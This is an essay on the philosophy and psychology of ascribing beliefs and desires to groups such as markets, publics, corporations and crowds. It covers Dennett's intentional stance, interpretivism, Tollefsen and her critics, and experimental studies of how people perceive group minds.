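# Ascribing beliefs and values to crowds, publics and civilizations: the intentional stance toward loose collectives

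## The intentional stance and the question about groups

People describe groups in the words they use for single minds. Financial reporters write that the market fears inflation, politicians claim that the public wants lower taxes, and historians write that a civilization valued honor above wealth. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears *attitudes*, and to say that a person or thing has an attitude is to *ascribe* it. Social scientists ascribe attitudes to groups too. The philosopher Christian List (2014) points out in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that economists often model a firm as a single actor with its own beliefs and preferences, and that game theorists modeled whole states that way during the Cold War.

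What would make a sentence like "The market fears inflation" true? "Maria fears inflation" seems to be true if Maria is in a certain state of mind, but the market has no obvious counterpart to Maria's mind. Some traders worry about inflation, others are betting that it will fall, many have no opinion, and no one is appointed to hold a view on behalf of the rest.

The difficulty is smaller for some groups than for others. *Organized groups*, such as companies, courts and hiring committees, have roles and a procedure for reaching decisions and acting on them, so anyone who wants to know what a court thinks about a case can read its ruling. *Loose collectives*, such as a crowd in a square, a market, a public or humanity as a whole, have no shared decision procedure and no authorized spokesperson. The line between the two is not sharp (a stock exchange has a board and a rulebook, but its traders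 decide nothing together), though the hard cases are clearly loose collectives.

According to a theory developed largely by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. The test doesn't require a brain, so a market could pass it. Dennett's first example was a chess-playing computer.

### Three ways to predict a machine

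In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly fall back on this stance when something goes wrong, such as when the computer doesn't respond because nobody has plugged it in.

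Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what its makers designed it to do. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions to work out the reply. Similarly, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

The *intentional stance* skips the design as well. The player asks which move is best, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has about the position, and expects that move. Dennett thought this the only practical option against the best programs of 1971, which had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. (The word "intentional" has little to do with doing things on purpose here. Philosophers use it for the way in which thoughts are *about* something.)

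Each shortcut saves work but adds a way to go wrong. Predictions from the design stance fail if the machine malfunctions. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail when the machine runs as programmed, if it was programmed too poorly to find the best move. Dennett called such predictions precarious, but defended them because they came true often enough to be useful.

### The procedure, step by step

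Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the intentional stance into a recipe with four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out, from the same facts, which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

Dennett's rule for the beliefs a system ought to have is to credit it with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. Someone who has sat in a room for an hour knows where the door is, but she probably does not know the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, although she could have counted. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a drinker wrongly thinks that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly thinks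 that he seems to see one there. For the desires a system ought to have, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the agent takes to be a good means to those ends. The predictor first assumes ideal rationality, with no contradictions and every relevant implication drawn, and lowers that standard as the agent makes mistakes.

Dennett illustrates the intentional stance toward a person with a telephone call. Mrs. Gardner answers the phone, and an observer hears only her half of the conversation. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and Mrs. Gardner asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The observer treats the caller as rational. The caller ought to believe that dinner is at home and that Mrs. Gardner wants wine, and ought to want a pleasant evening and a safe drive. The observer therefore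 predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside the house with two people and a bottle of wine in it. Dennett compares this observer with a Martian who predicts everything from physics. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating details such as the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away.

An observer can take the intentional stance toward a group as well as toward the caller. *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier, 2019) describes a team that looks after a philosophy department's library. An observer who treats the team as one rational agent can credit it with a desire to keep the books in order and a belief that sorting them achieves this. The observer then predicts that a book left on the table will go back to its proper place on the shelf. The prediction doesn't refer to any particular member, so it holds whichever of them returns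 the book, and it could well still hold after a complete change of staff.

Both examples are easy because step 3 has an independent basis. Dennett conceded in 1971 that ascribing beliefs and desires is circular, since an observer infers the beliefs from behavior by assuming the desires, and the desires by assuming the beliefs. A living creature's survival needs help settle which desires to ascribe, and the library team's assigned task does the same. A public or a market has neither, or nothing so definite, so anyone who wants to say which desires it *ought* to have must find another basis.

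Loose collectives also lack speech. In Dennett's example, a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. No observer could guess this from behavior alone, so the diner has to say it. A company can publish its plans in similar detail, but a crowd has nobody to speak for it, so the desires an observer can ascribe to it tend to be coarse.

### From a method of prediction to a theory of belief

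A method can predict a system's behavior without revealing what the system is really like. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer gives good predictions, and he did not mind whether anyone called them beliefs or something else. By 1981 he held that any system for which this strategy gives many reliable predictions is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably interpretable in this way. The view is called *interpretivism*, though some writers call it interpretationism.

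Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, states the view more precisely: someone believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe to them the belief that p. The interpreter is an idealized human being who misses no relevant behavior and makes no slips. She cannot already know the subject's beliefs, since that would make the definition empty. Observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett insists that whether it then succeeds is an objective fact, so belief is not a matter of taste.

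Donald Davidson, the other main source of interpretivism, approached it through language. He imagined a *radical interpreter* who knows neither the language nor the beliefs of the people she is interpreting. Her evidence, in Byrne's example, is that someone produced the inscription "es regnet" while it was raining. The words might mean that it is raining, or they might mean that the sun is shining, with the writer wrong about the weather every time. Davidson's *principle of charity* excludes the second reading by requiring the interpreter to assume that speakers are, by her own standards, mostly right about their surroundings and mostly consistent. Without this assumption, no behavior would count for or against any interpretation. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, an essay on Davidson, adds that being subject to standards of rationality is therefore essential to belief. For groups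 this becomes a *rationality constraint*: the attitudes that an observer ascribes to a public must mostly fit together and must make sense of what it does. Dennett's version is easier to extend to crowds and markets because it can start from any behavior, whereas Davidson's starts from sentences that somebody holds true, and a crowd or a market asserts none.

The main rival is *functionalism*, which defines a mental state by its causal role inside a system. Strohmaier describes the contrast as one between outer behavior and inner mechanism. For an interpretivist, the library team's trips to the shelves determine what it wants and believes, and its discussions about where to put the books do not. For a functionalist, the discussions matter because something inside the team has to play the causal role of a belief, responding to evidence and combining with desires to produce action. The skull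 marks a person's inside well enough, but groups have no such boundary, so Strohmaier proposes that a member's behavior belongs to the group's outer behavior only when it engages with something outside the group. Markets are an odd case by that standard because traders deal mostly with one another, so much of what people call the market's behavior would arguably count as internal.

### What "the public wants lower taxes" could report

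A simpler answer to the question about groups needs no theory of belief. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that talk of group attitudes is "plainly metaphorical". On his account, people who ascribe an attitude to a group are indirectly ascribing it to the members. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* states the simple version as a definition: a group believes that p if and only if all or most of its members believe that p. Such ascriptions are called *summative*. They don't require anyone to believe in group minds, and a pollster can check them.

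The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who introduced the label, objected with counterexamples. Every member of a philosophy department might privately think that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet for fear of how the others would react. It would be strange to call this the department's view. She argued that the account still fails if it also requires everyone to know what the others think. Suppose a company's dress code committee and phone committee happen to have the same members, who all openly disapprove of spandex at the office. The dress code committee can have a view on spandex while the phone committee has none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists accept that such cases refute the summative account. But the department and the committees are organized groups, so these cases do not show that "the public wants lower taxes" ever means more than that most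 people want them. Quinton's account remains the default for loose collectives, and anyone who claims more needs to give a reason.

List sorts what such sentences might report into three kinds of attitude. An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of individual attitudes under some rule, such as majority or average; Quinton's summative attitudes belong here. The result depends on the rule, and without a rule there is no fact about what the group thinks. The summary need not come from a poll. In the Iowa election market, traders buy and sell bets that pay $1 if a given candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral trader who gives the candidate a probability of *x* expects to receive

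*x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0 = $*x*,

and so will pay up to 60 cents if *x* is 0.6. List reads the going price as the market's aggregate degree of belief that the candidate will win. "The market fears inflation" would, on this reading, report something similar, taken from the prices of bonds.

A *common attitude* is one that every member of a group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Such attitudes let people coordinate. For example, a banknote keeps its value because its users hold the common belief that it has value. List warns that people may cooperate with a regime they all hate because each supposes that the rest support it. An interpreter who watched only the cooperation could ascribe to that public a loyalty that none of its members feels.

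A *corporate attitude* belongs to the group itself, as an agent with beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. List's examples of such groups are courts, firms and states. Corporate attitudes can differ from the members' own. A state, for example, may act on beliefs gathered by its intelligence services that most citizens have never considered. Often the attitudes have to differ, because majority views can be inconsistent. If one member of a three-person panel accepts both p and q, the second accepts only p, and the third accepts only q, then majorities accept p and q separately but reject "p and q". A pollster can report all three results, but a court has to act on a consistent view, so its procedure must overrule the majority on at least one of them.

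List denies corporate attitudes to the people who happen to be in Times Square, because they lack the structure to form any. He also denies them to a stampede, because its behavior makes no sense as the pursuit of a goal. One of these reasons can apply without the other, as markets show. If a bet that pays a dollar on p and a bet that pays a dollar on not-p together cost less than a dollar, a trader can buy both for a sure profit, and such trades correct the prices. The market's "beliefs" become coherent although nobody arranged for them to be. List regards that coherence as a byproduct of incentives and counts the beliefs as merely aggregate. An interpretivist who adds no further condition cannot dismiss the beliefs on those grounds, since the only test is whether the market's behavior is predictable as that of a rational agent, whatever the cause.

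### The minimal view

Interpretivism without any such further condition, applied to groups, is the *minimal view*. As an argument it runs:

1. To have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behavior an interpreter can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent.
2. Groups face the same test as individuals, with no extra requirement of organization, shared procedure or inner mechanism.
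3. Some groups, loose collectives among them, pass the test.
4. So some groups, loose collectives among them, have beliefs and desires.

Premise 1 is interpretivism, which functionalists reject. People who regard the intentional stance as a convenience also reject it. They can agree that we can predict a market by treating it as if it feared inflation, and still deny that it fears anything.

The dispute over premise 2 is about whether a group needs more than predictability to have beliefs. Deborah Tollefsen has defended interpretivism for organizations. A reader could accept her conclusion about companies but still require a crowd to have a decision procedure before ascribing beliefs to it.

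Premise 3 is largely empirical. It depends on how much predictive success an ascription needs, since we can predict even that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to. It also depends on whether treating a group as an agent lets us predict anything that we could not predict from facts about its members. Two further questions are whether a population whose choices conflict can satisfy the rationality constraint, and whether an observer can infer definite desires from a society's laws and budgets or from long-term changes in its culture. Premise 3 gets little support from how readily people talk about groups as agents, which is a fact about the speakers, without evidence that the predictions succeed.

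Line 4 doesn't imply anything about what anyone should do. List likewise intends his definition of agency as purely descriptive. If the public does want lower taxes, we still need a separate premise about the authority of such wants to conclude that a legislator or the designer of an AI system has any reason to act on them.

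## Tollefsen's argument that organizations have beliefs

Deborah Tollefsen defended interpretivism for organizations in a dissertation and two articles in 2002, and returned to the argument in a book in 2015. She concludes that some groups literally have beliefs and intentions. She has organizations in mind, and part of her argument depends on the groups being organizations.

### From talk about groups to real attitudes

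Tollefsen starts from the way people already talk. Her *Groups as Agents* (2015) gives the examples that Google intends to develop an automated car and that the U.S. government believes Syria has used chemical weapons. In her Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on collective intentionality, she argues that such talk is more than a useful fiction. Courts hold tobacco companies literally responsible for what they did, and she thinks a company can be responsible for an act only if it intended the act, so the intention should be literal too. She adds that if such ascriptions were all false, lawyers, journalists and social scientists would be continually spreading falsehoods, which she finds odd. Neither point is very strong. A court can hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence without asking what the employer intended, and people say every day that the sun rises without misleading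 anyone.

Tollefsen's better argument is that treating groups as having attitudes lets us explain and predict what they do. She takes this as prima facie evidence that the ascriptions are true, meaning evidence that stands until someone produces a reason against it. She concedes that false theories sometimes explain things well too.

Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, rejects analyses on which ascriptions of belief to organizations are true but are really about the members. Two of the philosophers she criticizes are Gilbert, who holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to believing it "as a body", and Raimo Tuomela, who holds that a group believes what its *operative members*, such as a company's directors, jointly accept as its view. Tuomela gives different sets of conditions for different kinds of group belief.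 In her encyclopedia article, Tollefsen imagines that General Motors and the Federal Reserve both believe that interest rates should be lower, but that the members of General Motors satisfy one of Tuomela's sets and the members of the Federal Reserve Board another. A description of how the members are arranged doesn't explain why the two organizations have the same belief, just as a description of two people's neurons doesn't explain why both count as believing that Columbus is the capital of Ohio. According to interpretivism, the organizations have the same belief because it makes sense of what each of them does.

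This reasoning helps only someone who already finds interpretivism plausible. Ritchie points out in a 2016 review of *Groups as Agents* that the book doesn't argue for interpretivism, and Tollefsen acknowledges this. She does defend it in her dissertation, building on Davidson and Dennett. She calls her position modest realism.

### Ford and the Navy

Tollefsen's two best-known examples come from *Organizations as true believers* (2002). In one, gas prices have risen and an observer wants to know what the Ford Motor Company will do. The observer treats Ford as rational, which for a car company means trying to maximize profits. Ford ought to want to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and it ought to believe that people are less likely to buy them when gas is expensive, so the observer predicts that Ford will discount them.

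This applies Dennett's method to a company instead of a person, and the observer doesn't need to know who runs Ford. But a company with that desire and that belief could also cut production, so to predict what Ford will do, the observer has to know something about how car companies usually respond.

The other example concerns gunfire during a naval blockade. An observer who wants to explain it reads the Navy's official rules of engagement, under which the Navy will, under certain conditions, fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. The observer can explain the shots by saying that the Navy believed the other ship had hostile intent and acted on its policy.

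Unlike a public or a market, Ford and the Navy each provide an independent basis for ascribing desires to them. Ford exists to make money, and the Navy has written down what it will do. Neither example includes a record of how often such predictions succeed, so the examples illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

### A rational point of view

In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), Tollefsen argues that an adequate interpretivism must make room for a *rational point of view*, and that an intelligible pattern of behavior is not enough. An agent's own actions make sense from this point of view, but the agent also deliberates from it, and it is a "locus of authority and responsibility". In Ritchie's summary, a rational point of view allows an agent to assess whether its attitudes are consistent and true.

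In related work on whether groups can have knowledge, Tollefsen describes a deliberator as something that others can charge with inconsistency or ambiguity. One of her examples is a college admissions committee whose three members vote on each applicant. Suppose the committee rejects one applicant for weak grades, then admits another with the same grades and nothing else to recommend him. Perhaps no member was inconsistent, because a different majority formed each time. A critic can still point out the inconsistency to the committee, which can then explain the difference or change one of its decisions. When its members do this, they reason as "we", which Tollefsen takes to mark the group's point of view.

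Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, describes a larger organization, Samsung, responding to criticism in this way. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone a few weeks after launch, and three major American newspapers published a letter signed by Gregory Lee, then a chief executive at the company. Writing as "we", Lee admitted that Samsung had fallen short of its promise of safety and quality and described its planned response. He might never have worked on the phone's design, and he would not make the changes himself. Altner notes that some philosophers regard such language as a trick for shifting blame from managers to an abstract entity. Even if they are right, Samsung's critics had somewhere to send their complaint and someone with the authority to answer it.

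Organizations may be less rational than Tollefsen's account suggests. According to *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019), people with an interest in the outcome constantly distort what an organization believes, what it intends and how it carries out its plans, so organizational intentionality "lacks overriding rational control". Tollefsen could reply that individuals with something at stake reason badly too, and that a rational point of view requires being open to criticism, not always being right. But if an organization never corrected an inconsistency that critics pointed out, there would be little reason to say that it deliberates.

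### Crowds and other unorganized groups

With this condition in place, Tollefsen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs and intentions is to be interpretable.
2. Being interpretable, in the full sense, takes a rational point of view.
3. Organizations have a rational point of view.
4. So organizations are interpretable, and they have beliefs and intentions.

The minimal view replaces line 2 with predictive success, a test that a market can pass without having anything like a point of view from which to deliberate. Suppose an economist points out that the prices of two opposite bets are inconsistent. Traders looking for a sure profit will correct them, as in List's example, but nobody will have considered the criticism on the market's behalf. Anyone who thinks that markets have beliefs therefore needs a different argument from Tollefsen's.

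Tollefsen accordingly concludes only that "certain groups" are agents, both in the paper *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* and in the book *Groups as Agents*. Ritchie describes the groups in the book as structured groups, such as corporations, governments and research teams, that have decision-making processes and can survive a change of members.

Her encyclopedia article does include a crowd, in an example from the philosopher John Searle. People sitting on the grass run for shelter when it starts to rain, each intending to reach it independently of the rest. In a second version, the runners are actors performing a scene in a play. The movements are the same, but according to Searle only the actors have a collective intention. Tollefsen uses the example against summative accounts, since adding up the individual intentions doesn't capture the difference. The example is also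 a problem for the minimal view, because an observer who treated either group as one agent that wants to get under cover would predict the same run to the shelter. If Searle is right, predicting that run isn't enough to show a collective intention. Tollefsen criticizes his further claim that such intentions exist entirely within individual brains, but she does not dispute his description of the runners.

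Tollefsen has some reason to extend her argument beyond organizations. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, observes that people routinely attribute beliefs to populaces, markets and even mobs, as well as to boards and courts. If this practice is evidence that boards have beliefs, it should be some evidence that mobs do too. Ritchie also reports that in *Groups as Agents* Tollefsen follows Dennett in holding that explanatory power justifies the assumption of rationality. If explanatory power were enough, we could also assume that a predictable market is rational, and the book would be closer to the minimal view than the dissertation is.

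Tollefsen could answer that the assumption includes an ability to assess one's own attitudes, and that supposing a market has this ability explains nothing further about it. This answer seems right for the market with the inconsistent prices. The traders' wish for profit explains the correction, so we don't need to suppose that the market noticed anything.

### Predicting the driver and not the car

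Backes (2021) accepts interpretivism for the sake of argument but denies that it implies that groups have beliefs. His objection, which he calls the target challenge, is that when we seem to predict a group's behavior, we may really be predicting its members' behavior. Someone following a car can predict that it will stop at red lights and slow down in heavy traffic. Nobody concludes that the car has beliefs, because we are predicting what its driver will do. Backes generalizes that if a distinct system Y is responsible for what X does, anyone who successfully interprets X is in fact interpreting Y. On this principle, the beliefs we ascribe to Ford belong to the executives who decide on discounts, and those we ascribe to the Navy belong to the high-ranking officers who direct it. Backes doesn't think he has to prove that we are predicting only the members, since Tollefsen's argument fails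 if that description is as plausible as hers.

One weakness of the comparison is that a driver is not part of the car, whereas Ford's executives are part of Ford. If parts count as distinct systems, the principle wrongly implies that we interpret a person's neurons and not the person, since her neurons are responsible for her movements. Backes could answer that we can interpret executives, but not neurons, as rational agents. That would save the principle, but he would then have to explain why a believer can't have other believers among its parts.

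Tollefsen could also point to cases in which the group's attitudes differ from its members'. A reviewer suggested to Backes a case in which no officer personally believes that the Navy should fire on a certain ship, but the rules of engagement require it, and the Navy fires. Backes replies that the officers believe that they should follow the rules, and that this explains the gunfire. It probably does, but an observer who wants to know when the Navy will fire still has to read the rules, and the answer would be the same if every officer were replaced. Whether this is enough to show that the Navy has beliefs depends partly on whether ascribing attitudes to it adds any predictive power, which Backes also denies.

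The comparison with a car also suits some organizations better than others. Altner points out that corporations are like tools in one respect, because people create them for a purpose and redesign or eliminate them if they don't serve it. He also discusses rogue members who hijack a group to further their own interests. If a manager runs a company only to enrich himself, an observer does better to predict what the manager will do. If managers come and go while the company keeps the same policies, it is much less clear who corresponds to the driver.

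Backes thinks that the challenge extends to less structured groups, such as an egalitarian collective that decides by consensus. If we know very little about what the members want and believe, we often can't predict what the group will do, in which case interpretivism implies that it has no beliefs. If we do know what they want and believe, we may only be predicting what a sufficient number of the members will do.

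Such a collective still has a decision procedure, which a crowd or a market lacks. Crowds and markets are more like traffic. The evening rush hour is predictable because many drivers each want to get home, but nobody thinks the traffic itself wants to go home. The first half of the dilemma is weaker for large populations. Insurers can estimate how many accidents a country will have next year while knowing almost nothing about any particular driver, but they do so from past accident rates, without treating the country as a rational agent. A defender of the minimal view needs cases where observers know equally little about the members and make their prediction by taking the intentional stance toward the collective.

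### Belief or mere acceptance

Backes's other objection is about whether the behavior reveals belief or acceptance. To *accept* a claim is to use it as a basis for reasoning and action, which one can do without believing it. For example, a defense lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Some philosophers, including Tuomela and K. Brad Wray, argue that groups can accept claims but not believe them. On Wray's account, belief is involuntary and involves a disposition to feel that something is true, while acceptance is voluntary and often depends on one's goals. By these criteria, a board's official position looks more like acceptance. Tuomela's directors might personally believe that it is wrong to fire 10,000 employees and still accept the opposite view as directors.

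Backes argues that behavior alone cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. If someone who wants to go to the bank turns left at the corner, an observer can't tell whether she believes the bank is to the left or merely accepts it. Likewise, we could predict Ford's discounts just as well by supposing that Ford *accepts* that people buy fewer large vehicles when gas is expensive. He concludes that interpretivism shows at most that a predictable system is either a believer or an accepter.

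Tollefsen suggests that accepting a claim entails believing it, at least to some degree. Backes considers this a serious drawback, since people seem able to accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it at all. Tollefsen has a better reply to the objection that belief can't be chosen. She argues that our inability to believe things at will may be an empirical fact about human beings rather than part of what belief is, so groups might be able to believe at will even if individuals can't. Gilbert complains that critics beg the question when they require group belief to have every feature of individual belief.

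An interpretivist can also deny that behavior is such weak evidence of belief. Backes's example involves a single turn at a corner, but an interpreter can observe behavior for longer. If a client offers to look after his lawyer's children, a lawyer who believes he is innocent may respond differently from one who merely accepts it. Similarly, a company that accepts an optimistic sales forecast only for a press release won't build a factory based on it. Some cases will remain undecided, but far fewer than the bank example suggests.

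The acceptance objection applies less well to loose collectives. An organization's views look like acceptances because somebody adopted them, often to suit the organization's goals. But nobody adopts the inflation forecast that economists infer from bond prices. If the market has an attitude toward inflation, it is hard to see how that attitude could be acceptance, although it may not be belief either. The objection also leaves open whether a group can want or value anything, since it concerns only belief and similar attitudes.

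### Opening the black box

Interpretivists disagree about how much an interpreter should know about a group's inner workings. *Externalists* hold that she can ignore what happens between the members, just as she can ignore what happens in a person's brain. A research project described on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, starts from an externalist hypothesis. It proposes that groups have beliefs and desires in exactly the same sense as people do, because their actions are most rational when interpreted that way.

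Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, defends an *internalist* version of interpretivism. He argues that an interpreter can ascribe attitudes to a collective accurately only by looking inside it, and that her primary evidence should be the attitudes of the members involved in its internal processes. In the Ford example, a discount on large vehicles could reflect a belief about gas prices, a plan to clear stock before a new model arrives, or a plan to undercut a rival. An interpreter who knew what the pricing team thought could tell these apart. Corver is still an interpretivist, since he treats what the members think as evidence about Ford's belief, whereas a summativist would identify Ford's belief with theirs.

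Members' attitudes, however, are sometimes poor evidence of an organization's attitudes. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, describe a company that hires a law firm to handle any legal trouble. The firm takes a position so complicated that nobody in the company can understand it, and the company may not even try. They argue that it is still the company's position. An interpreter who asked only the company's members would miss it.

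They also discuss a case from the philosopher Brian Epstein, in which the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority can set subway fares only after an official who is not on the board has gavelled it into session. The board members may all agree to raise fares, and may even think they have raised them, but without the gavel the board has decided nothing. An internalist can accommodate these cases by counting facts about the outside lawyers and the official as evidence too. The interpreter then has to know how the organization works as well as what its members think.

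A loose collective could satisfy only the externalist version. A crowd has members with attitudes, and an interpreter can ask about them, but it has no process by which some of those attitudes come to count toward the attitude of the whole. An interpreter who looked beyond the crowd's behavior would find a distribution of individual opinions, which supports only an aggregate attitude in List's sense. Political movements fall in between. SCOOP's *New article from Fabian Corver on explaining collective agency* suggests that Corver's approach could apply to them as well as to corporations, which is plausible for a movement with a steering committee. For a movement of strangers who attend the same protests, the interpreter can rely only on their outward behavior, and Corver thinks that this is not enough even for a company.

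## How people ascribe minds to groups

Tollefsen and other interpretivists start from the way people already talk about groups. Psychologists and philosophers have studied that practice in surveys and experiments, mostly since the late 1990s. People see more of a mind in some groups than in others, but they often respond to different features from the ones philosophers think matter.

### Seeing many people as one thing

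In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell coined the word *entitativity* for the degree to which a collection of people has the nature of an entity. Psychologists now mostly use it for the degree to which people perceive the collection as one thing. Phillips, in *Entitativity and Implicit Measures of Social Cognition*, illustrates the idea by contrasting a North Korean military parade, where everyone marches in step in the same uniform, with a busy day in Times Square, where strangers walk in different directions for different reasons. Campbell suggested that observers see people as a unit when they are close together, resemble each other and share a common fate, much as observers see a single figure when nearby dots move together. He offered no evidence for this, and Phillips says the idea received little attention until around 2000.

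Lickel and colleagues (2000), in *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity*, asked people in the United States and Poland to rate 40 groups on entitativity and on eight other properties, such as size, duration and the similarity of the members. According to Castano (2003), the entitativity scale ran from "not at all" a group to "very much" a group. Groups scored higher on entitativity when their members interacted more, shared more goals, were more alike and cared more about the group.

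The groups fell into types. Participants rated intimacy groups, such as families, as the most entitative, followed by task groups such as committees and sports teams, then social categories such as women or doctors, then loose associations (a Macmillan psychology textbook gives the example of people who like classical music). Phillips also lists transitory groups, such as people waiting at a bus stop, at the bottom. Participants were evidently not rating how well organized a group is, since they ranked families above committees, which have more formal decision procedures than most families.

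A crowd of strangers would presumably rank near the bottom. In *What is a group*, Ploetner and colleagues report that people see loose associations as short-lived, with little similarity among members and few common goals. A national public might rank higher, since the paper treats U.S. citizens as a social category.

The same people can also seem more or less of a group depending on what we call them. Phillips describes a study by Bangerter (2005) in which participants rated age groups under different labels. Participants saw "Baby Boomers" as more of a group than people born between two given years.

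These perceptions affect how people treat a group. In an experiment by Gaertner and colleagues (2008), which Phillips also describes, each participant sat in a room with three people who were secretly working for the experimenters. The three either wore matching volleyball shirts while two of them chatted about a game, or wore no team shirts and said nothing to each other. Each participant then either lost a rigged card draw or was scornfully told to leave by one of the three. Participants later chose how loud a noise the others would have to hear, and chose the loudest noise when the person who rejected them seemed to belong to a team. They seem to have held one person's rudeness against the whole group.

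### From one thing to one mind

People can see a collection as one thing without seeing a mind in it. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people describe simple shapes moving around a screen as if the shapes had purposes. Bloom and Veres (1999) replaced each shape with a cluster of shapes. When the clusters moved in a suitably structured way, viewers found them about as purposeful as single shapes.

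In four online experiments published in 2012, Adam Waytz and Liane Young tested how a group's cohesion affects whether people ascribe a mind to it. They first asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, including McDonald's, the U.S. Marine Corps, vegetarians and all Facebook users. Participants rated how much each group had a mind of its own, meaning it could make plans, have intentions and think for itself. They also rated how much its average member had a mind and how cohesive the group was. Ratings of group mind rose with cohesion (a correlation of .87, where 1 is the maximum) but fell as ratings of the members' minds rose (−.60). A follow-up with 18 people and 20 different groups gave similar correlations of .91 and −.71.

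McDonald's differs from the world's Facebook users in many ways besides cohesion, so these correlations can't show that cohesion is the cause. Waytz and Young therefore gave 62 people varying descriptions of the same student clubs. Some participants read that the members of a drama club all came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, were all seniors, lived in the same house and had recently performed together. Others read that the members came from all over the world, lived all over the city and had performed in separate casts. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the group mind of clubs described as cohesive at 4.48 on average, and that of clubs described as scattered at 3.15. They rated the average member's mind at 5.43 in the cohesive clubs and 6.05 in the scattered ones.

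In their last experiment, 25 people watched animated fish and rated the mind of the group and of its average member. When the fish were the same size and swam in coordination, the average ratings were 4.72 for the group and 2.52 for the average member. When the fish varied in size and swam without coordination, the ratings were 3.36 and 5.16.

Waytz and Young offer several explanations of this trade-off. People may infer a single mind from cohesion and many minds from variety, or they may stop looking for other minds once they have found one that explains what the group does. *Lost in the crowd* reports a similar effect for individuals. Participants in its experiments ascribed less mind to someone in a larger group, and more to someone who seemed distinct or distant from the other members.

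Tollefsen would hardly count living in the same house as evidence that a drama club has beliefs. Waytz and Young also asked participants how hierarchical each club was, and the answers didn't vary systematically with cohesion. So an inferred stronger chain of command probably doesn't explain why participants ascribed more mind to the cohesive clubs.

### Beliefs without feelings

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked which mental states people are willing to ascribe to a company. As Sytsma and Machery describe the study in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, participants rated ten sentences about the fictional Acme Corp. from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed states such as believing that profits will soon increase or intending to release a product in January. The other five ascribed *phenomenal* states, those that it feels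 like something to be in, such as experiencing great joy or vividly imagining a purple square. Every sentence in the first group averaged above 5, and every sentence about a phenomenal state averaged below 5.

The word "feeling" also seemed to matter. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of conscious experience and don't apply it to companies because of what companies are made of. The lack of a human body is apparently not the reason, since people asked whether a chair could feel happy or sad after a sorceress had given it a mind gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme.

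Sytsma and Machery repeated the ten-sentence study with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They gave another 22 people sentences about Acme's behavior. Half described things companies do, such as suing a competitor, and half described things only individuals do or undergo, such as eating a burrito or having insomnia. The table shows the lowest and highest average rating for each kind of sentence.

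| Kind of sentence about Acme | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions, wants, knowledge, decisions | 5.2–6.6 | 5.6–6.5 |
| Phenomenal states | 2.1–4.7 | 1.6–4.0 |
| Things companies do | not tested | 6.2–6.7 |
| Things only individuals do or undergo | not tested | 1.2–2.0 |

The bottom two rows suggest another explanation for the low ratings of phenomenal states. It may sound weird to call Acme joyful simply because Acme can't smile, laugh or wag a tail. Knobe and Prinz had argued that a company could behave much as a depressed person does. When Microsoft's cash flow drops, for example, one department might warn the others, which would then stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery reply that people reading about Acme are unlikely to imagine anything so specific. An interpretivist should like their explanation, because it implies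 that people ascribe to a company the states its behavior could reveal.

Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, noticed that the sentences Knobe and Prinz compared differed in more than the word "feeling". They were "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" and "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling", and only the second includes what Acme is upset about. Arico instead tested "McDonalds is upset" and "McDonalds is feeling upset", each with and without the court ruling, along with the same sentences about a man called Donald. The word "feeling" made no significant difference. Adding context made the sentences about groups sound more natural but had no effect on the sentences about individuals.

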